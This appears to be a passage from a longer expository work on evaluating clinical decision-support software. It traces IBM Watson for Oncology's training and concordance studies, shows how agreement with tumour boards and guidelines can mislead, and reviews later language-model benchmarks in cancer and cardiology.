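When a doctor entered a patient's details, such as age, cancer stage, test results and earlier treatment, Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red). It also displayed supporting published studies.

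For *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017), reporters from the health news site STAT watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. At one point the oncologists had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. They chose colours for the options even though there was little evidence for any of them, and one oncologist said it was hard to know whether something should be green without evidence.

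The training took no account of whether earlier patients had lived or died. The studies Watson cited to support a recommendation came from a separate search and did not determine the recommendation, so they sometimes did not fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had.

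Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, and said the hospital followed clinical evidence where it existed. His defence is reasonable for rare cancers, which most hospitals seldom see. It is weaker when the hospital is compared with another major cancer centre, whose doctors also have vast experience and may have drawn different conclusions from it.

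STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described two presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and senior IBM Watson Health executive, gave inside the company in mid-2017. According to the presentations, one or two doctors trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients. They used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had taken statistical advice on how many to use. Averaging over so few doctors can remove little of their personal habits, however many cases they work through.

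In one of Norden's examples of bad advice, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding because it can cause fatal haemorrhage.

IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to customers and new evidence, and that its 11 software releases in a year had included national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding patient was part of system testing, not a real person, and said treatment decisions always required a doctor. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents.

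The hospital also defended the invented cases. It said its doctors had started with past patients' records in 2014, but standards of care changed so fast that the records went out of date, and that invented cases could cover a wider range of treatments than individual patients had received. Invented cases do avoid the problem of outdated records, but they train the system on what one or two of the hospital's doctors would do now instead of what the whole hospital did in the past.

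Accounts differ on how much Watson relied on national guidelines. STAT reported that its recommendations came entirely from the hospital's doctors, and Norden noted in presentations that the doctors' advice sometimes departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes a system built on NCCN guidelines and American clinical experience. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) gives an intermediate account, in which the candidate treatments came from NCCN guidelines and the hospital's database, and a confidential scoring method ranked them.

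Kim and colleagues' results fit that middle account. They compared Watson's recommendations for 69 patients at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea with the choices of the hospital's tumour board, a group of cancer specialists who decide treatment together. According to the paper's table, Watson's green or orange options fell within NCCN guidelines for 64 patients, and the board's choices did for 67. But the board's choice was among Watson's green options for only 32 patients. NCCN guidelines often list several acceptable drug combinations, so two groups of doctors can follow them and still rank the options differently.

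By contrast, clinicians in a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients attributed 33% of disagreements to Watson's departing from NCCN guidelines, according to Wu and colleagues. The extent to which Watson's recommendations reflected guidelines or the hospital's preferences probably varied with the cancer and the software version.

### What counts as a match

A concordance study usually starts with patients a hospital has already treated. Someone types each patient's details into the software, and the researchers compare its output with what the tumour board decided.

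The researchers must first decide whether an orange option counts. It makes a large difference:

| Cancer and country | Patients | Board's choice was green | Board's choice was green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, India | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Colorectal, South Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Stomach, South Korea | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Lung, China | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% |

The best-known figure, 93%, comes from *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), in which Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues compared Watson with the tumour board at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore. Several of the paper's authors worked for IBM. One of them, Norden, told colleagues in 2017 that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

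Counting orange options as agreement makes low scores less likely. If a board chose each of five drug combinations equally often, software that coloured one green and two orange at random would match the board 20% of the time on green alone and 60% of the time on green or orange. The wider count is useful for measuring how often the board's plan was among the software's acceptable options. But a doctor who took the green option would often have given a different treatment from the board's.

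Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients and reported overall concordance of 81.52% when both green and orange options counted as agreement. That figure covers only 1,807 patients from eight of the studies, and the paper's breakdown by cancer stage adds up to 84.2%. When only green counted, concordance across all nine studies was 52.74%. In the seven studies with complete data, the board chose a treatment that Watson marked red for 9.55% of patients and one that Watson did not offer for another 6.33%.

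Agreement studies may also exclude patients whose cases the software cannot handle. The Chinese lung cancer study began with 182 patients and excluded 33 whose cases Watson did not support. Of the remaining 149, 98 were matches, a concordance of 65.8%. Counting the excluded patients as mismatches would have lowered concordance to 54%.

### Which patients the researchers include

Early results from Manipal, presented at a 2016 conference, showed 90% concordance for the 638 breast cancer patients. The ASCO Post's *IBM Watson for Oncology Platform Shows High Degree of Concordance* also reported concordance of nearly 80% for cancer that had not spread to other organs, 45% for cancer that had, and 35% for tumours without high levels of the protein HER2. Since 80% and 45% cannot average to 90%, the researchers must have counted concordance differently for the subgroups, perhaps by including only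 green options.

The gap in concordance between the subgroups matters more than the level in either one, because it makes a hospital's overall concordance depend on its mix of patients. At those rates, a hospital where 90% of patients have cancer that has not spread would report concordance of 76.5%. A hospital where 50% do would report 62.5%, even with the same software and equally predictable doctors.

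Concordance also varies with the type of cancer. The highest figure in Wu and colleagues' range, 95.83%, comes from a study of Chinese patients in which treatment was concordant for 23 of the 24 with ovarian cancer. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. The same study found 11.9% concordance for 42 patients with stomach cancer, which is below Wu and colleagues' range. An average can hide such differences even within one type of cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reported 91% concordance for 250 patients in Shanghai overall, but 72% for those with stage II rectal cancer.

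### Whether the doctors have seen the answer

A blinded tumour board decides without knowing what the software recommended. If the board sees the recommendation first, some of the agreement may be deference. Wu and colleagues summarise an American study of 88 breast cancer cases that measured how seeing Watson's advice changed agreement. Blood cancer specialists chose treatments in line with Watson's in 60.7% of cases on their own and in 88.5% after seeing its advice. For breast cancer experts, agreement was 80.8% both times.

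At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager at the hospital's majority owner. A concordance study there would have found near-perfect agreement however good or bad the advice was.

The Manipal researchers described their study as double-blinded, but other studies are less clear about blinding. Choi, Chung and colleagues, who ran the Korean stomach cancer study, write in one part of *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (2019) that the board had already recommended treatment for every patient, and in another that it made its final decision with reference to Watson's choice. Seven of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled used no blinding or did not describe any. Zhou and colleagues judged that this would not affect the results, but the American figures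 suggest that it could.

Letting doctors reconsider can also raise concordance. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, objected that the Manipal researchers calculated concordance twice, which gave the oncologists a chance to change their preferred treatments. There can be good reasons to reconsider, such as a new drug. But if a board reviews only its mismatches, concordance can rise but not fall. If a board agrees with the software on 75 of 100 patients and then switches to the software's choice for 15 of the other 25, concordance rises to 90%, even though nobody has checked the original 75 for shared mistakes.

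### Agreement expected by chance

Two sets of recommendations can match often simply because both favour the same common treatment. Cohen's kappa is a score that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each side recommended treatments at its usual rates but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

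If the board and the software each recommended chemotherapy for 90 of 100 patients, they would match on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they matched on 90, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each recommended chemotherapy for half the patients, they would match on about 50 by chance, and 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80.

Kim and colleagues calculated kappa for their colorectal patients, though not for whether the board and Watson picked the same drugs. They compared the two on whether each one's choice fell within NCCN guidelines. The table's totals imply that the two matched on this for 64 of 69 patients, or 92.8%. But because nearly every choice fell within the guidelines, chance alone would produce 90.3%, and kappa was only 0.255. (The paper's text gives 88.4% as Watson's concordance with the guidelines, but only the table's figures reproduce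 this kappa.)

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that comes from shared habits. If two groups of doctors learned the same mistaken rule and applied it to the same patients, their kappa would be 1. Kappa also cannot show which policy is better. For the thousand patients in the earlier example, a model that always recommends B, the worse treatment, matches 80% of the clinicians' decisions. That is the agreement expected by chance for a model that always gives the same answer, so its kappa is 0. A model that always recommends the better treatment also has a kappa of 0.

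### Why doctors and Watson disagreed

A widely reported low score also came from Gachon. *Use of a cognitive computing system* (2017) compared Watson with a blinded tumour board. Concordance was 73% for the 340 patients with colon cancer and 49% for the 185 with advanced stomach cancer. According to Fierce Biotech, the investigators explained that doctors in the United States and South Korea have access to different drugs. Norden told Business Insider that the two countries' guidelines for stomach cancer differ.

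Choi and colleagues later listed the reasons. For 38 of their 65 patients with stomach cancer, the Korean board's choice did not match Watson's green options. For 19 of these, who had already had surgery, the board chose S-1, a chemotherapy pill that is routine in Korea but not in the United States. Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation for 13 of them and a two-drug combination for the other six. For another 11 patients, whose cancer had spread and tested positive for HER2, the board and Watson chose different drug combinations. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, three refused a drug that Korean insurance did not cover, and two had complicated medical histories. In 30 of the 38 cases, the disagreement was therefore between two hospitals' usual regimens.

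Insurance can change concordance without any change in the software. Wu and colleagues describe a Korean study in which concordance for colorectal cancer that had spread fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after national insurance began paying for a newer class of drugs. Local doctors switched to the new drugs while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy, so the earlier 64.2% had partly reflected what Korean patients could afford.

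Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate from the Chinese lung cancer study that concordance would have risen from 65.8% to 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs widely used in China. Watson also recommended a class of breast cancer drugs that was not yet on sale in China. These recommendations accounted for 40.5% of the disagreements among 102 patients whose breast cancer had spread, for whom concordance was 27.5%.

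These explanations show why the choices differed, but not which was better for the patient. Chinese doctors gave chemotherapy first when trastuzumab, a drug for HER2-positive breast cancer, cost too much, but Watson's recommendation may well have been the better treatment for anyone who could afford it. The choices for the 19 stomach cancer patients are harder to judge, because that would require comparing S-1 against chemotherapy and radiation in similar patients, which a concordance study does not do.

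### Concordance as evidence

In 2017, Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson on 31 fictional patients. About a third of its recommendations matched Danish best practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. The hospital decided not to buy it. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, drew on interviews with people involved in this and other Danish projects to argue that neither high nor low agreement is good evidence of quality.

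One doctor told Tupasela and Di Nucci that Watson's American trainers gave weight to some studies that Europeans discard. The Danish doctors put more trust in Nordic research, which can draw on cancer registries covering whole populations. Tupasela and Di Nucci describe these as value judgements about evidence, hidden in Watson's undisclosed scoring. The Danish doctors' preference is also a judgement, and a concordance rate of one third does not show whether they or the American trainers weighed the studies better.

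Their argument rests on four imagined situations:

| | Watson recommends the best treatments | Watson recommends poor treatments |
|---|---|---|
| **High concordance** | The doctors already choose well and learn nothing new | Both choose badly, and the agreement reassures everyone |
| **Low concordance** | Patients would do better if the doctors followed Watson | Patients would do worse if the doctors followed Watson |

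Concordance measures whether the system and clinicians choose the same treatment, not whether that treatment helps patients survive. High concordance may simply mean that they share habits, such as the old routine of giving oxygen for suspected heart attacks.

When Watson and the doctors disagreed in these studies, either could have the better plan. The doctors had the better one in a case described by Zhou and colleagues, in which a Chinese patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The standard chemotherapy and radiation that Watson recommended could have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill him, so the doctors treated the infection first.

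Kim and colleagues describe a disagreement in which Watson's recommendation may have been better than the clinicians'. It involved stage II colon cancers with high microsatellite instability, a sign that the tumour's cells repair DNA poorly. Several studies had found that standard chemotherapy after surgery does not help patients with these cancers. Most clinicians may still prescribe it when the patient has other high-risk features, but Watson recommended monitoring alone. This disagreement lowers concordance as much as one in which Watson was wrong.

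Tupasela and Di Nucci would prefer studies that follow patients for years under different treatment guidelines. A few studies did compare survival. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, China. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. The difference persisted after statistical adjustment, but it may still reflect the patients' condition, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it or the disease is too advanced. Wu and colleagues raise this concern about a similar result for colorectal cancer, where patients with advanced disease had both lower concordance and shorter survival.

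### The case for measuring agreement

Concordance is still somewhat informative, more so than in the four situations, where each side's recommendations are either all good or all bad. If the software and the board pick the same treatment for 95% of patients, the shares of patients for whom they pick the best treatment can differ by at most five percentage points. For example, if the board is right for 90% of patients, the software is right for between 85% and 95%.

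A developer can check agreement with local doctors in days, using existing records and without exposing any patient to the software's advice. When the local doctors are good, a very low score is a reason to investigate the disagreements before anyone uses the product. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* argues more modestly that agreement with experts would reassure clinicians. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal told STAT that for every patient his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for, so software that reproduced the board's decisions in seconds could extend them to more people.

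The guarantee holds only if the software commits to one treatment, so a score that counts orange options does not provide it. It also holds only for patients like those in the test, so agreement in Bangalore was weak support for using Watson in a Mongolian hospital without cancer specialists, where nobody was in a position to notice a mistake. Concordance also counts all disagreements equally. The recommendation to give bevacizumab to a bleeding man would have lowered it no more than a harmless choice between two similar drugs.

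A safety check also needs a result that counts as failure, and IBM's public statements made it hard to tell what that would be. IBM advertised that Watson "agrees" with expert physicians in the vast majority of cases. According to Business Insider, IBM also saw some disagreement as a good sign, since software that always agreed would add little value. When concordance fell to 49% in Korea, Norden thought the tool needed customising for local practice.

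Customising the software raises concordance almost by definition, because it then repeats what local doctors have taught it. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, where oncologists added Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, the programme's manager told STAT that some saw little point in being told what they already do. Separating useful disagreements from dangerous ones requires a different kind of test, such as the blinded expert panel that Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) used in Thailand for *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*.

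### Agreement studies since Watson

IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022, but researchers have since applied the same method to language models. Wu and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2025 and found 15 that tested such models on cancer treatment. All of them used a tumour board's decisions as the reference standard, and half had 20 patients or fewer, so one patient could change the result by five percentage points or more. For breast cancer, reported concordance for ChatGPT-3.5 alone ranged from 16% to 83%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 93% on 171 prostate cancer patients. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

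The wording of the prompts also affected the results. Several research teams kept revising their prompts until the models' answers came closer to guidelines, and one improved concordance by including guidelines in the prompt. If a team revises its prompt using the same patients it uses for the final score, that score will overstate how well the model performs on new patients.

Companies still cite agreement with clinicians. In 2025 the American firm Doctronic compared its language-model software with clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. It reported that the treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Different diagnoses can lead to similar plans because many minor illnesses call for the same rest, fluids or painkillers, but the gap also shows how broad a category "aligned" can be. The study did not measure whether patients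 recovered.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Agreement on urgent-care plans is indirect evidence for that task, where dangerous errors are probably rare. If clinicians would renew 98 of 100 prescriptions and stop the other two for safety reasons, software that renewed everything would agree with them 98% of the time. Its kappa would be 0, and it would miss both patients who needed to stop the drug.

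## Comparing recommendations with clinical guidelines

Stanford's researchers checked their learned lists of orders against published guidelines. Because these guidelines come from outside the hospital, they can expose habits that all its doctors share. To interpret agreement with a guideline, an evaluator also needs to know how often the doctors themselves follow it and how much evidence supports each recommendation.

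### Turning a guideline into a test

The evaluator first chooses a guideline that is independent of the software. HemaGuide, an AI system for blood cancers described in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, follows its own hospital's decision flowcharts. It matched the tumour boards' decisions in 53 of 64 cases. If an evaluator also used those flowcharts as the reference standard, any local habit built into them would count as correct. NCCN guidelines avoid this problem for most hospitals, and so does BMJ Best Practice, which Google used to build a benchmark.

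Evaluators also need to choose the right edition of the guideline. They should judge a decision made in 2012 against the edition in force then, because nobody could have followed a later one. They should test software that doctors will use this year against the current edition, which a model trained on records from 2012 could fail even if it follows the 2012 edition. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a program that converts an NCCN guideline into test questions and can do so again for each new edition. It produced 1,586 questions, and when clinicians audited a sample of the hardest, they could trace 95% of the sample directly to the passage cited.

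Next, the evaluator turns the text into rules that a computer or a reviewer can check. The Dutch guideline on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, for example, includes these:

- Stage I: no chemotherapy.
- Stage II with a high-risk feature, such as a perforated bowel, and without microsatellite instability: consider chemotherapy.
- Stage III: a fluoropyrimidine with oxaliplatin, unless the patient cannot take oxaliplatin.

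A whole guideline produces far more rules. Hendriks, Verbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical decision trees support systematic evaluation of multidisciplinary team recommendations*, used a Dutch breast cancer guideline that their group had converted into 60 decision trees. The trees use 114 items of patient information and give recommendations for 376 combinations of features.

Medical records often lack some of those items. Hendriks and colleagues found complete information for the decision about drug treatment before surgery for only 13% of 394 patients. The item most often missing was whether the cancer had spread, which doctors tend not to write down when they see no sign of it. Treating that item as known would have made the information complete for 99% of patients. An evaluator should choose such assumptions before scoring, since they determine which patients the test includes.

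Applying guidelines to real patients by hand is slow. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours working out what NCCN guidelines recommended for 121 lung cancer patients. Ready-made benchmarks save this work, but they don't all measure the same thing. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares three. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions and scores only the final answer. MEGA-CDP also scores the path through the decision tree, so a model cannot get full marks by reaching the right treatment for the wrong reason. LungCURE's scenarios come from American and Chinese guidelines, but its answer key is clinicians' own decisions, so a high score shows agreement with clinicians.

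The evaluator must then decide how to score permitted alternatives. If a guideline allows either surgery or drugs first, both should count as matches. If it says only "consider chemotherapy", giving or withholding it may both be acceptable. One solution is to report exact and partial matches separately. Wu and colleagues describe a study that did this with Oncoguide, free software that presents Dutch cancer guidelines as decision trees. For 118 breast cancer patients, the tumour board's decision matched the software's recommendation exactly in 85.3% of cases and partially in another 8.8%.

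Finally, the evaluator records the grade of evidence behind each rule separately from the strength of the recommendation, because a guideline can recommend something strongly on poor evidence. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* examined 12 guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association and found that 232 of the 504 recommendations based on low-quality evidence were strong. An evaluator who recorded only strength would give these the same weight as strong recommendations backed by large trials.

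### Three comparisons

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 cases. Usual practice and the guideline agree on 800 of them and differ on the other 200.

| Cases | Number | Model matches practice | Model matches guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and guideline agree | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Practice and guideline differ | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 800 (80%) |

The model agrees with clinicians in 92% of cases and with the guideline in 80%. The clinicians also follow the guideline in 80% of cases. Where they depart from it, however, the model follows the guideline only 20% of the time. Almost all of the model's agreement with the guideline comes from cases in which copying the clinicians also satisfies the guideline.

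A second model could also have 80% guideline concordance, but for the opposite reason. Suppose it matches the guideline in 640 of the 800 cases where local practice agrees with the guideline, and in 160 of the 200 where practice differs. It makes many more mistakes than the first model on ordinary cases, but it has not learned the local habit. Evaluators can't distinguish the two models by guideline concordance alone, but they can by concordance with clinicians, which is 92% for the first model and 68% for the second if the second follows local practice in the remaining 40 cases.

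When there are only two possible treatments, the three overall rates are enough to find how often the model follows the guideline against the clinicians. Let $a$ be the model's concordance with clinicians, $g$ its concordance with the guideline, and $c$ the clinicians' own concordance with the guideline. Among cases where clinicians and guideline differ, the share in which the model sides with the guideline is

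$$\frac{1 + g - a - c}{2(1 - c)}$$

In this example, the result is (1 + 0.80 − 0.92 − 0.80) / 0.40, or 20%. With three or more treatments, the model's recommendation, the clinicians' choice and the guideline's recommendation can all differ, so the evaluator has to count case by case.

In practice, $c$ varies widely. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* found that breast cancer boards agreed with guidelines in 69% to 98% of cases across 11 studies. At Leipzig's university cancer centre, 76% of decisions on gastrointestinal cancers fully followed German guidelines, according to *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations*. Software that copied the Leipzig board perfectly would also score 76%, and a developer could present that as evidence that the software mostly follows guidelines.

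*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared ChatGPT's recommendations, the tumour board's recommendations and the German guideline with one another for 30 patients. ChatGPT and the board both followed the guideline fully in 17 cases. ChatGPT was more likely to depart from the guideline when the board did, and it departed seriously in only one case where the board followed the guideline fully. The paper attributes this pattern to complex cases that leave room for discretion. Habits shared by ChatGPT and the board would also produce it, and 30 cases are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

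### A model of one tumour board

In *Computational prediction of multidisciplinary team decision-making for adjuvant breast cancer drug therapies*, Lin, Pokorny and colleagues (2016) tried to predict the decisions of a tumour board in Sydney. They used 1,065 cases of early breast cancer that the board had discussed between 2007 and 2015. After each patient's surgery, the board considered chemotherapy, hormone therapy and trastuzumab. It could recommend a treatment, advise against it or leave it for discussion with the patient.

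The researchers trained several kinds of model on recorded features such as age, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes. The best models predicted recommendations with an AUROC of 0.940 for chemotherapy, 0.899 for hormone therapy and 0.977 for trastuzumab. For comparison, they worked out what the NCCN and European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) guidelines would have recommended for each patient, using editions from the preceding years.

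The table shows how well each source predicted the board's chemotherapy decisions. Sensitivity is the share of the board's "yes" decisions that the source also marked "yes", and specificity is the share of "no" decisions that it also marked "no".

| Source | Sensitivity and specificity, "for discussion" counted as yes | Sensitivity and specificity, "for discussion" counted as no |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 93% and 89% | 86% and 95% |
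| ESMO guideline | 55% and 78% | 60% and 82% |
| NCCN guideline | 97% and 12% | 82% and 71% |

NCCN's specificity rises from 12% to 71% only because of how the researchers scored permitted alternatives. The guideline used "consider" or similar wording about chemotherapy for 47% of these patients, and firmly recommended against it for only 8%. Counting "consider" as a yes makes the guideline appear to recommend chemotherapy for nearly everyone.

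Under either rule, the model predicted the board's decisions better than the guidelines did. It had learned from the board's earlier decisions, while the guidelines contained no information about the board. A guideline would have perfectly predicted a board that always followed it, so the model could do better than a guideline only by predicting when the board would depart from it.

The results for the other drugs fit this explanation. The board agreed with the guidelines in about 85% of decisions on hormone therapy and 96% on trastuzumab, and for these treatments the model and the guidelines did not differ significantly in performance. For chemotherapy, the board agreed with ESMO in only 57% of cases and with NCCN in 47%, and the model clearly outperformed both guidelines.

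The published figures also limit how often the model could have matched a guideline when the board did not. If "for discussion" counts as yes, the model's sensitivity and specificity imply that its recommendation differed from the board's in about 9% of chemotherapy decisions. The board departed from ESMO in 36%. Even if all the model's differences from the board fell within that 36%, it would have matched ESMO in only a quarter of those cases. It therefore reproduced the board's departure in at least three-quarters of them.

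Lin and colleagues suggest that the board considered things guidelines leave out, such as patients' preferences and local resources. That may be partly true, but the model had no direct record of either, so it must have predicted departures from the guidelines largely from the features it did have, including age. In a simpler model, the odds that the board would recommend chemotherapy fell by 14% for each additional year of age, or about 78% over ten years. This pattern could reflect sound judgement about who benefits, older patients' own wishes, or a habit of undertreating them.

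Lin and colleagues could not estimate effects on survival, so their data do not show which it was. They proposed that models like theirs could pass a board's expertise to smaller or remote hospitals. The models would also pass on the Sydney board's threshold for giving chemotherapy, whether or not it was good.

### Watson against Dutch and American guidelines

Earlier studies of Watson for Oncology mostly compared it with doctors. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) compared it with the Dutch colorectal cancer guideline, using Oncoguide to look up the guideline's recommendation. The researchers listed every feature that could change either system's advice and built 190 synthetic cases from different combinations, to include both common and unusual patients.

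For each case, they scored every treatment option from −2 to +2 by how closely Watson's advice matched the guideline, then added up the scores for a total between −12 and +12. Recommending an unsuitable treatment lowered the total more than listing it for consideration. They also attached a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not support, and an orange flag if Watson listed it for consideration.

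Under the Dutch guideline, 69 cases (36%) received a red flag and 96 (51%) an orange one. The same cases received no flags under the American NCCN guideline, and the median score rose from +3 to +5. Watson's extra chemotherapy was therefore acceptable under the American guideline, and a Dutch hospital that had seen only that comparison would not have learned that it conflicted with the Dutch one.

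The flags detect only chemotherapy that the guideline would not give, so a case in which Watson left out necessary treatment would lose points without being flagged. The percentages describe synthetic cases, 110 of which were stage II, and are weak evidence of how often Dutch patients would have received different advice. Keikes and colleagues did not judge whether Watson or the Dutch guideline had the better plan. They suggested regularly running a fixed set of test patients through the software, so that doctors could learn when an update had changed its advice.

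### When the guideline rests on weak evidence

Many guideline recommendations have little evidence behind them. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) examined 76 heart guidelines that the main European and American societies published from 2013 to 2024. Only 14.1% of recommendations had level A evidence, which requires several randomised trials or a single large one. Another 46.0% were at level C, the lowest, which Gomes and colleagues describe as expert opinion. Yet 48.9% of all recommendations were in the strongest class. The share at level A did not improve over the 12 years.

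Many recommendations in cancer guidelines also lack the strongest evidence. *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations* found that 9.7% of radiotherapy recommendations in NCCN's 2020 guidelines were in category 1, the highest. Most of the rest were in category 2A, for which the panel agrees on the treatment but the evidence is weaker.

When software's output differs from a recommendation that rests on expert opinion, the evaluator may only be comparing one group of doctors' preferences with another's. But the guideline also contains better-supported recommendations, and an evaluator can report concordance separately for each level of evidence. An overall figure can hide serious failures, because software that got every level A recommendation wrong could still score 86% on a test with the same mix of evidence as these heart guidelines.

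In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since superseded, on recommendations from the American Heart Association and grouped its errors by the type of evidence and the strength of the recommendation. The model answered 94.0% of questions correctly and made 158 errors. Of these, 81 were on recommendations based on limited data, 20 on those based on expert opinion and only three on those based on level A evidence. Class 2B recommendations, which weakly favour a treatment, accounted for 115 of the errors. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 showed similar patterns.

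The frequency of weak recommendations cannot explain most of this clustering, though it could explain part of it because these are counts rather than rates. In the 12 American heart guidelines described earlier, about 16% of recommendations were weak, while class 2B accounted for 73% of GPT-4o-mini's errors.

Wang and Chen conclude that the model's uncertainty reflects the ambiguity of the evidence. This would be reassuring if the model recognised weak evidence, but on a separate set of questions about systematic reviews, even the larger GPT-5 correctly identified the quality of the evidence only 38.8% of the time. The 94% may also overstate how well GPT-4o-mini performed. The reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that nearly every question had the same correct answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about as well or better. The three errors on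 level A recommendations probably deserve more attention than the 115 on weak ones, where a doctor could reasonably decide either way.

Direct questions are also easier than consultations. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) turned 32,155 guideline recommendations into multi-turn conversations and tested eight language models released between April 2024 and August 2025. The models followed the relevant recommendation in 21.8% to 63.2% of conversations, though they recognised it considerably more often. The benchmark records each recommendation's date, country, strength and level of evidence, so a researcher can check whether a model fails to follow well-supported recommendations.

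### Guidelines that differ or do not fit the patient

Guidelines also differ from each other. In Lin and colleagues' data, ESMO and NCCN gave the same advice on chemotherapy for only 30% of patients. Much of the disagreement came from how firmly they worded their advice. Because NCCN used "consider" much more often than ESMO, they could not have matched for more than 42% of patients even if they had agreed completely on the medicine. They also differed on the medicine itself. NCCN recommended a 21-gene test for some tumours and ESMO did not, and they set different thresholds for treating patients with one to three affected lymph nodes.

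Some guidelines take prices into account. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists* describes a Chinese guideline in which a treatment usually must be accessible and covered by national insurance to reach the top level. An expensive drug can rank lower even when good trials support it. A model trained in a richer country might therefore score lower against this guideline for recommending the drug that works best.

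An evaluator can deal with this by scoring the software against two or more guidelines and reporting separately the cases on which they agree. A mismatch in those cases is harder to attribute to a national preference. For chemotherapy in the Sydney data, this would leave fewer than a third of the patients, so the test needs a large initial sample. Guidelines also go out of date between editions. If a trial published since the last edition supports the software's choice, a reviewer should mark the mismatch as unresolved until the guideline panel has considered the trial.

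Recommendations for patients with several diseases are harder to score, because most guidelines deal with one disease at a time. A guideline for arthritis may recommend an anti-inflammatory painkiller that a guideline for kidney disease warns against, so no choice would match both. Older patients are often hard to score for the same reason. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* found that breast cancer boards followed guidelines less often for older patients and in some studies treated them less intensively. One study linked older age to less use of chemotherapy and trastuzumab but did not examine how this affected the patients.

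Leaving such patients out would make the test easier and hide the failures that affect them. It is better to keep them, report their results separately and ask clinicians to review the mismatches. Cases for which the guideline has no recommendation also need their own category. In Leipzig, researchers could not judge 8% of the board's decisions, mainly for this reason. In one colorectal cancer study that Wu and colleagues describe, Oncoguide's recommendation matched the board's in 81% of cases, but the guideline had no recommendation for 92% of the mismatches. Without those cases, concordance would have been about 98%.

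Doctors can also have good reasons to depart from a guideline that does apply. *Evidence-based cancer care* examined 579 patients at an Austrian hospital, where the tumour board followed guidelines fully in 78.2% of cases and departed from them seriously in 60 cases. The reason was the patient's preference in 24 of those 60 and other illnesses in nine. In Leipzig, the main reasons were other illnesses and enrolment in clinical trials. If software recommended chemotherapy because the guideline called for it, even though the patient had refused it, its concordance with the guideline would rise but the advice would be useless.

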